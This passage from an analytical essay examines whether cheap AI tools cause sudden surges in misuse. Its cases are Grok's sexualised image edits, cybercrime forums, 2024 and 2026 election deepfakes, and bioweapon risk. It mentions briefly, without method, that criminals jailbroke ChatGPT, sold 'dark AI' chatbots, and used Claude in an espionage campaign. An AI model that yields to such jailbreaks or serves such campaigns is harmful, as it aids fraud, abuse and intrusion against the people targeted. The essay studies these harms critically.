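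The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, making up a few per cent of image conversations on most days. Of the 839 users responsible, the 170 who had done it more than once accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases in the sample, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. Closing those nine accounts would have prevented their share of the cases, at least until the users opened new ones.

This is some evidence against a tipping point, because most of the practice on X did not outlast the easy feature. The test is imperfect because people could move to Grok's website, an easy substitute where the January restrictions did not apply. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women still on that site in June 2026, and that the companies removed them shortly afterwards. Clubic's *Malgré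 ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

By the definition used here, the surge was abrupt for every government involved. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation the same day, three days after the paywall. X could have changed Grok within hours but took about eleven days from the launch of the editing feature. X was slow more because of its priorities than because it had trouble detecting the problem. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation shortly before the surge. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's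 three annual reports on risks to its users mentioned Grok.

### Takedowns, payments and laws

Grok's case was unusually easy to reverse because one company controlled both the tool and the platform where the images appeared. Elsewhere, different parties control them, and attempts to reverse the misuse have been less successful.

MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether these events together reduced activity on 4chan and two large forums they do not name. For each site, they estimated how active the deepfake section would have been without these events, using a weighted mix of other pornographic sections whose activity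 had matched it before the vote.

One forum gained about 737 deepfake posts and 111 newly active contributors a week above the estimate. The other gained 103 posts a week in its AI section but showed no significant change in its sections for fakes and for celebrities. 4chan's request board gained about 3,300 posts a week, but this result is the least certain because only nine other boards were available for comparison.

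Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro attribute this mainly to users moving from MrDeepfakes, but that can't be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of some 130 a week, and the first forum alone gained more than five times that. The first forum's growth also began in March, before the vote. Their method controls for anything that affects a whole site, but it can't rule out the effect of a better image generator released that spring, which would have raised activity only in the AI sections. The study shows that the bill and the shutdown did not produce a visible drop. It ends in September 2025, so it tests whether an announced law deterred people who had little reason to fear it yet. The researchers found no evidence that the three sites were taking images down.

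Lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californian visitors. Pressure on payments and advertising seems to have worked less well. One site for sharing image models began accepting cryptocurrency after its card processor dropped it, and Meta was still running nudify ads more than a year after journalists first reported them, according to The Quint.

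Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to delete an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can report platforms that don't comply to the Federal Trade Commission (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). This should help on mainstream platforms. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual sexual content over three weeks, but quickly removed images reported as copyright breaches. Platforms still don't have to act until the victim has found the image and requested its removal.

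States have gone further. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Musk and the apps, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is so broad.

A 2025 British law made it a crime to create or request a sexual deepfake of an adult, but the offence came into force only in February 2026, a month after the Grok surge. An EU ban on the tools themselves applied from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child abuse material, or that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity without their explicit consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). Providers must also build in safeguards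 before selling in the EU.

That definition may not cover many of the images on X. An edit that puts someone in a bikini need not show intimate parts, and Indicator doubted that such pictures would qualify for removal under the American law either. In Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases, 42% of requests asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity, and the rest asked for changes to outfit, pose or framing. Many of the 3 million images in the CCDH's estimate might therefore be lawful in Europe today, even if they distress the people in them.

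*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though one day is too short to judge the law. The European Commission has started with companies it can reach, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). In Thorn's survey, the few young people who admitted to making deepfake nudes had mostly found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. The Commission's separate investigation of X over Grok, opened in early 2026, was still under way when the ban took effect.

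## Scams and cybercrime

Fraud takes more steps than posting a sexual deepfake, which usually does all the harm the poster intended. After a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a convincing message, a stranger has to answer it, someone may have to keep that stranger talking for weeks, and the money has to reach an account the fraudster can safely empty. Fraudsters have quickly adopted AI to write messages, but there is much less sign that they use it for the later steps.

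### Cybercrime as a business

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Silicon den* that cybercriminals are entrepreneurs who face most of the problems that technology start-up founders face. They use six factors, illustrated here with phishing for bank passwords, to explain why some crimes grow and others stay small.

1. Preconditions are the infrastructure that makes the crime possible. Nobody could phish for online banking passwords before banks went online.
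2. Barriers to entry are what a newcomer needs, such as a copy of the bank's website.
3. Pathways to scale turn one successful theft into thousands, for instance by renting the fake website to other criminals.
4. Bottlenecks are things that run short as the business grows, such as accounts to receive the stolen money.
5. Defenders may be absent or ineffective, which lets the crime keep growing.
6. Saturation sets the eventual limit, as when too many gangs are after the same victims.

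Criminals also lack investors, so they must pay for new projects out of their takings. On their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Hughes and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Silicon den*, add that criminals have no legal protection from predatory rivals and that arrests remove talented people. New criminal techniques therefore tend to mature slowly, and many fail before they grow.

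The argument that harms appear abruptly is mostly about barriers to entry. Judging by Anderson and colleagues' account, a crime can still stall at several points after many people have taken it up.

#### Why a cheaper first step may change little

A hypothetical gang sends a million messages a week and gets 500 replies. Its staff can handle 100 conversations a week, and one in ten ends with the victim agreeing to pay. The gang controls enough bank accounts to receive 12 payments a week. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies the gang's capacity by ten at different steps.

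| What AI changes | Replies | Conversations | Victims who agree to pay | Payments collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times as many messages | 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times as many conversations possible | 500 | 500 | 50 | 12 |
| Both | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 12 |
| Both, plus ten times as many accounts | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, AI could write nearly all the gang's messages without adding any victims. The example is a little too simple, because a gang with 5,000 replies could pick out the most gullible people and persuade more than one in ten of those it talks to. But its staff could still handle only 100 conversations. As with the combined barriers described earlier, people would credit the last improvement with a surge that the earlier ones made possible.

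Research on older frauds suggests that getting the money out is often the limiting step. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites a study that followed spam from the email to the sale and found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases. Spammers could replace a domain name or a server far more easily than one of those banks. Van Wegberg (2018) tracked eight dark-web markets over six years, from Silk Road to AlphaBay, and found that cash-out services had more listings and higher revenue than anything else sold to cybercriminals. Cryptocurrency has since changed how criminals move money, so the limiting step may now be different in some frauds.

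### What criminals say to each other about AI

Three research teams have looked for evidence of AI in the online forums where criminals swap advice and sell services. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) used data from Flare Systems, which monitors criminal forums for its customers. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) used data from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum similar to Reddit.

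| | Period | Material | How they studied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 | 97,895 threads, later 175,290 | Read 3,203 threads, and 575 for the extension |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 conversations on 21 forums | Read and coded all of them |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | February 2018 to January 2026 | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments | Searched for 32 AI-related terms |

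#### Little help for beginners

Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI on cybercrime forums up to the end of 2025, but little disruption. Beginners struggled to write working malware with chatbots because they could not spot or fix mistakes in the code. People who could already program used chatbots much as other programmers did, to look up errors and save time on routine code. Most cybercriminals didn't need new code, since ready-made scripts were for sale or free on the same forums.

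Sellers advertised "dark AI" products such as WormGPT as chatbots without safety restrictions. These products attracted excited discussion and many requests for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found hardly anyone describing success with them. When the apparent developers of one product left the market, they wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT, or tricking it into ignoring its rules. By late 2024, jailbreaks had become harder to find and often stopped working within a week.

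AI caught on where criminals had already automated their work and earned very little from each attempt. They used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, to run social media bots, and to keep up conversations in romance scams. Even there, some of the gains disappeared as these markets became saturated. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the junk websites, so their owners produced more pages to make up for it. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people had either turned to chatbots or become suspicious of automated replies. A few went back to slower, more personal conversations for which they could charge more.

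The extension to July 2026 showed more change in adoption than in crime. From January, forum users took up Claude for programming in large numbers, as the software industry was also doing. They used it mainly for the ordinary code that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and in a typical thread someone announced a finished program and then failed to make money from it. People used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, mostly for tedious administrative work and running bots. Users also talked more about phone farms, which are racks of mobile phones that make automated accounts look like separate people.

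The size of the change is uncertain. If the archive covered the same forums throughout, the number of threads matching the search terms rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. But the terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", and the archive may have added forums. An AI classifier also supplied 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read for the extension, and Hughes and colleagues had warned that the threads it picked in the first round greatly overrepresented AI-assisted coding. A separate count of threads naming Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, though, so the adoption is probably real.

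#### Curiosity and doubt

Dupont and colleagues began with 12,707 threads that Flare's search tool returned for a question about malicious uses of AI, and kept 163. They excluded conversations about sexual images, which came mostly from low-skilled forums, and about using AI to predict cryptocurrency prices, which looked like attempts to swindle other criminals. They sorted the remaining threads using Rogers's theory of how innovations spread.

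The most common theme, at 24.4% of everything the researchers coded, was how to misuse ordinary products. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal tools, and DeepSeek in 17. Forum members liked models they could run on their own computers because nobody could monitor their use, but several said these were too weak for serious work. The researchers counted 27 purpose-built criminal tools, but 21 came up only once or twice.

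Worries made up another 17.6% of the coded material. Some members doubted that AI could write reliable malicious code. Others assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic pass information to the police, or feared that a criminal AI tool might secretly send its seller whatever the buyer stole. One gave this last warning about an automated calling product. In Rogers's terms, these fears make a tool harder to try and its results harder to observe, because a successful user has reason to keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues call such influences "change retardants" and concluded that in the first half of 2025, AI use among these criminals was still at the stage of experimental curiosity and confined to a small group of innovators.

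Members were more hopeful about using AI for scams than for hacking. They discussed chatbots that train callers to manipulate a particular company's staff, synthetic voices with a victim's local accent, and agents that negotiate unsupervised with ransomware victims. An agent that negotiates ransoms is easier to discuss than to build, so these discussions are better evidence of where members expected AI to help than of how they were using it.

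#### From hacking tools to laundering

Sundriyal and colleagues sorted the nine Dread communities by the job each does in a fraud, using six stages that run from preparation to payout. Anderson's six stages instead describe how a criminal business grows. Sundriyal's team then counted posts and comments that mentioned AI before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share mentioning AI |
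|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (hacking tools) | 65,332 | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition (stolen card data) | 102,059 | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique (fraud methods) | 171,290 | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity (forged documents) | 16,645 | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution (attacks on banks) | 6,467 | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction (laundering) | 11,231 | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community took up the subject immediately and accounts for 62% of all mentions. But the first mention in the execution stage came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came in February 2025, 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning the police could get by watching the early stages.

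The evidence for the delays is only eight comments and posts, which is too few for an estimate. If AI mentions were equally likely in any of the 38 months after ChatGPT's release, the three mentions in the execution stage would all fall in or after the eighteenth month about one time in six, so that delay could easily be chance. On the same assumption, the five mentions in the laundering community would all fall in or after the twenty-seventh month only about one time in 300, but this also assumes that they were independent. All five were replies, and several could have come from one conversation.

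The low overall level of AI talk in these two communities is better established. If they had mentioned AI as often as the community for fraud methods did, they would have mentioned it roughly 11 and 19 times instead of three and five. The reason is less clear. People who launder money may have taken longer to find a use for AI, may have little use for it, or may not discuss it in a semi-public forum. Sundriyal and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They do find that posts about laundering drew more replies than posts about any other stage, perhaps because each case needs its own solution. That would fit the idea that getting the money out remains hard.

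### The figures that rose quickly

The much more dramatic numbers in security news mostly measure the early steps of a fraud, or count harm that involved AI without showing how much of that harm AI added.

Spam is the clearest example. Researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda, an email-security company, estimated in 2025 that AI had written 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected that April, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get an employee to send money. AI helps spammers more because they need many variations on a message to get past filters, and it can write these at almost no cost. Business email compromise takes only a few short messages, and most of the work is finding out who pays the invoices. Short messages are also harder to identify as AI-written, so 14% may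 be an underestimate.

The 51% figure is the share of spam written by AI, so it doesn't measure how much spam there was. AI could have replaced half of the human-written spam without changing the total, or it could have doubled the total while human spammers sent as much as before. As noted earlier, phishing reports to the FBI did not rise noticeably in the first year after ChatGPT's release, which fits substitution better. The change also wasn't abrupt for companies like Barracuda, which can update their filters far more often than once every two years. Barracuda sells protection against such email, so it benefits from a headline that half of it is now machine-written. The much lower figure for the costlier fraud helps sales less, which is a reason to take the comparison seriously.

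#### Cloned voices and video calls

In early 2024, according to Hong Kong police, an employee of a multinational company there sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were deepfakes. The company was later identified as the engineering firm Arup. The case shows that the method can work and that one success can be very profitable, but it doesn't show how common the method is, because failed attempts would not have made the news.

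On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, most discussion of voice cloning and deepfake video in fraud against companies was people sharing news reports. The practical accounts came from romance scammers. One, posting in early 2025, described using a cloned voice to answer victims in real time, sending a photograph with the victim's name on it if they asked for proof, and making a deepfake video call in rare cases. In Dupont and colleagues' data, a seller offered an automated caller that would phone victims in various languages and persuade them to reveal the one-time codes that banks send.

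Romance scams and fake executive calls use similar technology, but a romance scammer can practise on many people at low cost. Someone impersonating an executive has one chance to fool an employee and must know the company well enough to answer questions. This may be why forum users describe romance scams as a routine activity and fake executive calls mostly as news, although the professionals who make those calls are also less likely to discuss them there.

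#### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI recorded over 22,000 complaints involving AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of more than $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. Reported losses from all cyber-enabled crime were $16.6 billion in 2024, so AI-enabled fraud would account for around 5% of losses if the 2025 total was similar.

The $893 million figure covers a single year, so it can't show whether losses jumped. It may also be far too high or too low, because victims who don't realise that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, while others may blame AI for a convincing human impostor. Some frauds that involved AI might have happened without it, so the figure is not the amount that AI added to losses.

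Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that almost every cybercrime is reported as sophisticated, even ordinary ones, and argue that this follows from the incentives of those involved. A company that lost customer data looks less careless if the attackers were highly skilled, and a scam victim may feel less foolish if the scammer used AI. Police forces and security companies also find it easier to ask for money to fight a new threat than an old one.

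#### Claims from companies and researchers

In 2025 a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-enabled. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked the claim, and Dupont and colleagues cite it as an example of how readily the field overstates what AI is doing. They also cite early evidence from Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing, that AI tools make online scams much larger and more profitable. Even if scams that use AI do earn more, high earnings may lead to AI use rather than result from it, since gangs that already earn a lot can afford to buy the tools.

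AI developers publish reports on the criminals they have caught using their models. The most discussed is still Anthropic's from November 2025, which describes a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. Anthropic estimated that up to 90% of the work ran without human direction, a figure that outside researchers questioned. Anthropic also reported that Claude hampered the attackers by making things up, and that they mostly used AI to coordinate widely available hacking tools on a larger scale rather than to invent new ones.

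Such reports are both valuable and hard to check because only the developer can see the conversations. A developer can also benefit from showing that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works. As with the child abuse figures, a rise in the number of cases from one report to the next may be an artefact of reporting.

The forum researchers have interests too. Collier co-authored *Silicon den*, the paper on "sophisticated" attacks and Hughes's study, so a finding that cybercrime has barely changed supports views he already held. Dupont's co-author Paquette works for Flare, which would presumably sell more subscriptions if criminals were using AI to great effect. Their study found mostly doubt and experimentation, and it is somewhat more credible because that result runs against Flare's interest.

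### What the forums can't show

The three studies draw on places where criminals talk to strangers, but the most damaging cybercrime may be organised elsewhere. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercriminal groups that amount to firms, with programmers, managers and protectors. DarkSide and REvil, the ransomware groups behind the 2021 attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Kaseya, were highly professional organisations of this kind. A firm that builds a good AI tool can keep it for its own staff.

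Hughes and colleagues accept that their data leaves out closed groups, but they argue that useful techniques tend to leak. If AI were transforming hacking, they would expect somebody to be selling tools, tutorials or services based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. Dupont and colleagues' data offers some support, because it includes forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, and there was plenty of doubt about AI there too. XSS, one of the forums they class as elite, supplied 30.6% of the conversations. The study did not use the more than 240 million messages that Flare had also collected from criminal Telegram channels, so its data covers only part of the conversation.

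The argument from silence has a bigger weakness. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of using AI to write articles for junk websites peaked early and then declined steadily. They suggest that people probably stopped asking for advice because the methods worked. If that is right, a lack of discussion about AI in hacking is not strong evidence that hackers aren't using it. Their complaints about broken code are better evidence, since criminals with a reliable method would have little reason to keep complaining for months, although the criminals who complain may not be the ones who matter most.

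#### Agents and the remaining bottlenecks

Another objection is that the studies describe weaker models than those available now. Dupont's data stops in July 2025, Sundriyal's in January 2026 and Hughes's in July 2026. Criminals may also have needed more than a few months to make use of the stronger hacking models described earlier, such as GPT-5.5. Hughes and colleagues found that restrictions on the leading chatbots slowed criminals down partly because the unrestricted models they could download were much worse, so this effect may weaken as downloadable models improve.

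How much this matters depends on which step limits the crime. Finding a way into a company's network takes skill, so an agent that does it cheaply could make a large difference, particularly to states and ransomware gangs that already know what to do once inside. The forums are least informative about these attackers.

Hughes and colleagues think coding skill was never the main limit on ordinary fraud. The harder part is the tedious work of running servers, dealing with customers and cashing out while the police and platforms try to stop the fraud. AI agents are getting better at this kind of work. Up to July 2026, the researchers found almost no market for agents that would run a criminal service from start to finish, but the growth of such a market would most clearly show that their conclusion is out of date.

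AI could also increase cybercrime even if no criminal uses it well. Forum members reported falling prices for programming work and fewer freelance jobs, and skilled developers who lose their income may turn to fraud. More criminals would then have the necessary skill, even if AI did not lower the skill required.

Forged identities may matter more to the final step than any of this. Banks and payment companies check who is opening an account, often by asking for a photo of a document and a short video of the applicant's face. Some forum members in Hughes's data discussed using deepfaked images and video to pass these checks. If deepfakes did so reliably, fraudsters could open accounts about as easily as they now write messages. The invented gang could then collect all 100 payments instead of 12, and the AI tools it had used for years to little effect would suddenly increase its income.

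## Expected surges that did not come

Students, fraudsters and makers of sexual deepfakes all took up AI quickly for at least part of what they do. But anyone who studied only harms like these would overestimate how often a cheap new tool leads to a surge, and would struggle to identify the cause. For example, cheap, easy software was available before sexual deepfakes spread. By 2024, equally cheap and easy software could fake a politician's voice or face, yet the surge in political fakes that many people expected that year did not come.

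### The 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. A 2023 article had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

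Other researchers expected much less. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI makes false stories easier to write but no easier to put in front of readers. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study communication and persuasion, were also sceptical in 2023. The warnings are hard to evaluate because none said how many fakes to expect, but the counts that followed were low.

Kapoor and Narayanan tested their own forecast in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. In 39, nobody meant to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters. Four more were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 attempts to mislead voters worldwide. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated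 the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an image editor or a voice actor, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars.

They had an interest in being proved right, but other people's counts support the same conclusion. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) collects many of these counts, which come from the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the News Literacy Project (an American non-profit), the fact-checkers at Logically Facts, academic researchers in India, and Meta.

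| Who counted | What they counted | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes, UK general election | 16 cases |
| Alan Turing Institute | The same, EU and French elections | 11 cases |
| News Literacy Project | Misinformation about the US election | about 6% |
| Researchers in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
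| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during elections | under 1% |

Meta had a reason to prefer a low figure, and its count covers only posts that fact-checkers examined. The WhatsApp sample therefore matters more, since Meta did not compile it and the share was about the same.

The Turing Institute found "far higher" volumes of AI disinformation in the United States than in other countries, though the volumes were still moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The institute's Sam Stockwell told the British Parliament that its research had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*). King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* cites an earlier figure from the institute, which found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national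 elections, but the 112 included elections that had not yet taken place.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Misuse became more varied after 2024. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, fakes that were harder to debunk, and efforts to plant false material in the data that chatbots learn from. In Utah, the lieutenant governor warned voters about an AI-generated image of election results posted before the polls closed (Route Fifty, *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

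The largest change came in the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) tracks political ads that campaigns made or enhanced with AI. The project had found 33 by May, backed by about $20 million in spending, and 164 by early September, backed by almost $80 million. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) gives the project's October figures as 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending reached $187 million and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

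These totals are cumulative, and the project thinks they are too low because AI use is often impossible to spot. A rise of more than 3,000-fold in one election cycle is far too large to be explained by better searching. Congress has passed no law on AI in elections.

Much of this was not misuse as defined here. The project counts ads that used AI to improve a background as well as ads that fabricate an opponent's words. In September, 69% of the ads carried no disclaimer about AI, but no federal rule required one. It is unknown how many of the ads deceived anyone.

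There is also no sign yet that the ads worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports for NPR that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. That is weak evidence by itself, since he might have won by more without the fakes. Republicans also ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily, but the results alone don't show how they would have done with ordinary ads. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Between 2024 and 2026, political use of AI went from rare to common, but the effect people feared remained undetected.

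### Cheap to make, expensive to show

AI made convincing political fakes cheaper to produce, but cost had deterred hardly anyone. A party or foreign government that wants to deceive voters can already afford to spend a few hundred dollars on it.

Political deception often doesn't require AI. In 2024, someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election. They worked well enough because people who want to believe a story rarely examine the images closely.

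Getting a message seen costs more than producing it, so voters' attention limits propagandists much as the supply of bank accounts limits fraudsters. Campaigns spent an average of more than $600,000 on each of the 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan project had found by October. That money paid for showing the ads, so even free production would have saved only a small part of the total cost.

Persuading voters is harder still. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months but changed turnout only slightly. Most people interpret political news through their existing loyalties and judge a video partly by who shares it. A shaky clip from the BBC convinces more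 people than a polished one from a stranger, and using AI to polish a video doesn't make its source more trustworthy.

Personal targeting may do little to change this. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data gathered during the midterms will help companies aim future ads at very narrow audiences. But in experiments with GPT-4, messages tailored to individual readers were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

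Conversation is a more serious challenge to the argument. Talking to a chatbot has changed people's minds in experiments, for example about conspiracy theories and vaccination. But the volunteers were paid to take part, and a campaign can't make voters talk to its chatbot. If voters went to chatbots on their own, whoever controlled the chatbot, or corrupted its data, would already have their attention. Few do so yet. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms. Most political questions to chatbots were factual, and in one audit the answers about how, when and where to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate. If the 8% grew to a majority, the companies that run the chatbots would no longer lack reach, and the forecasts of 2024 would be worth reconsidering.

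#### Who wants to be caught

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because secret deception carries legal and reputational risks. On this account, the risk of getting caught explains the absence of the expected fakes better than the difficulty of getting attention does.

The best-known American deepfake of 2024 fits this well. In January, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. But the political consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt.

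If attention is the obstacle, deceptive fakes should stay unimportant however acceptable they become, but if reputation is the obstacle, they could spread quickly through social contagion once campaigns see rivals using them without penalty. The jump in AI ads shows that campaigns lost their reluctance to use AI within two years, but not that they lost their reluctance to lie with it. A separate count of deceptive AI ads would be the most useful next piece of evidence.

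### What the counts could miss

Low counts of AI fakes may partly reflect poor detection. If fact-checkers recognised only one AI fake in ten and mistook the rest for ordinary fakes, the true share could be up to 10%, rather than the under 1% that Meta reported. AI would still account for a smaller share than older methods. Such a large error is also unlikely for the most common trick, a real picture with a false caption, because a checker can often find the original.

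AI-generated text is much harder to catch than deepfakes. Investigators in Ghana found 171 fake accounts that used ChatGPT to promote one party in the 2024 election, according to an article from the University at Buffalo. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had placed almost 100 invented stories in real news outlets under the names of seven fictitious reporters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes that case and tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio and video, even their own. A database of deepfakes would probably miss both the Ghanaian accounts and the Iranian stories.

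Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, polls or turnout would have shown something odd. This rules out only large effects, since a one-point shift would be lost in ordinary polling error but could still decide a close race. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to be involved in rigging the vote, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Researchers who studied the case think distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain the result better than the recording does, but nobody can observe how the election would have gone without it.

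Deepfakes can also do harm without changing any votes. Stockwell's evidence to Parliament describes British voters who were unsure whether genuine election material was real, a candidate abused by strangers who thought the candidate was AI-generated, and women in politics who were depicted in deepfake pornography. In a small German experiment, people who had seen deepfakes found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning that the clips were fake. Counts of viral fakes would miss nearly all of this. However, there is little evidence so far that such doubt has become widespread, and politicians who now dismiss real recordings as AI could deny things before the technology existed.

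The warnings may have helped prevent the surge they predicted. American regulators punished the robocall, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 campaign. But prevention is unlikely to be the main reason the surge didn't come. In 2026 the Brennan Center still found serious gaps in the chatbots' safeguards and campaigns used AI far more, yet AI still had no visible effect on the results.

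### Harms with few possible perpetrators

Weapons-related misuse, such as getting a chatbot's help to make a biological weapon, has also not surged, but its absence should be interpreted differently from that of political fakes. Millions of people could make a political fake, so a count at or near zero is evidence of what people choose to do. Very few people want to cause mass casualties, and most of them lack other things they would need. An adoption curve for this group would describe a few dozen people whom no survey could find. The useful measure is therefore the probability of a first event in any given year, not takeover time.

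If N groups are trying and each has a yearly chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a year is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If N groups each have a small chance p of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to N × p. In a hypothetical example, 50 groups each have a 1 in 2,500 chance, so the combined chance is about 2% a year. AI could double that 2% by doubling each group's chance or by adding 50 equally capable groups.

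Ten years would then pass without an event 82% of the time at the original risk, and 66% of the time at double the risk. A decade without an event would thus be only about 1.2 times as likely if AI had left the risk unchanged as if AI had doubled it. The lack of attacks is therefore very weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated. It is also a mistake to expect a visible build-up before the first attack, since the risk can double without any event occurring.

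Better evidence comes from testing whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

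### When people adapt first

Forecasts of a surge often assume that only the misusers will change their behavior. The essay *Always Account for Adaptation* compares this assumption with its author's expectation in early March 2020 that COVID-19 would sweep through a society that hardly reacted. Most societies did react, some of them drastically, and for many people the response shaped those years more than the disease did. The essay predicts a similar pattern for AI, in which much of the damage is inconvenience and lost trust rather than successful attacks.

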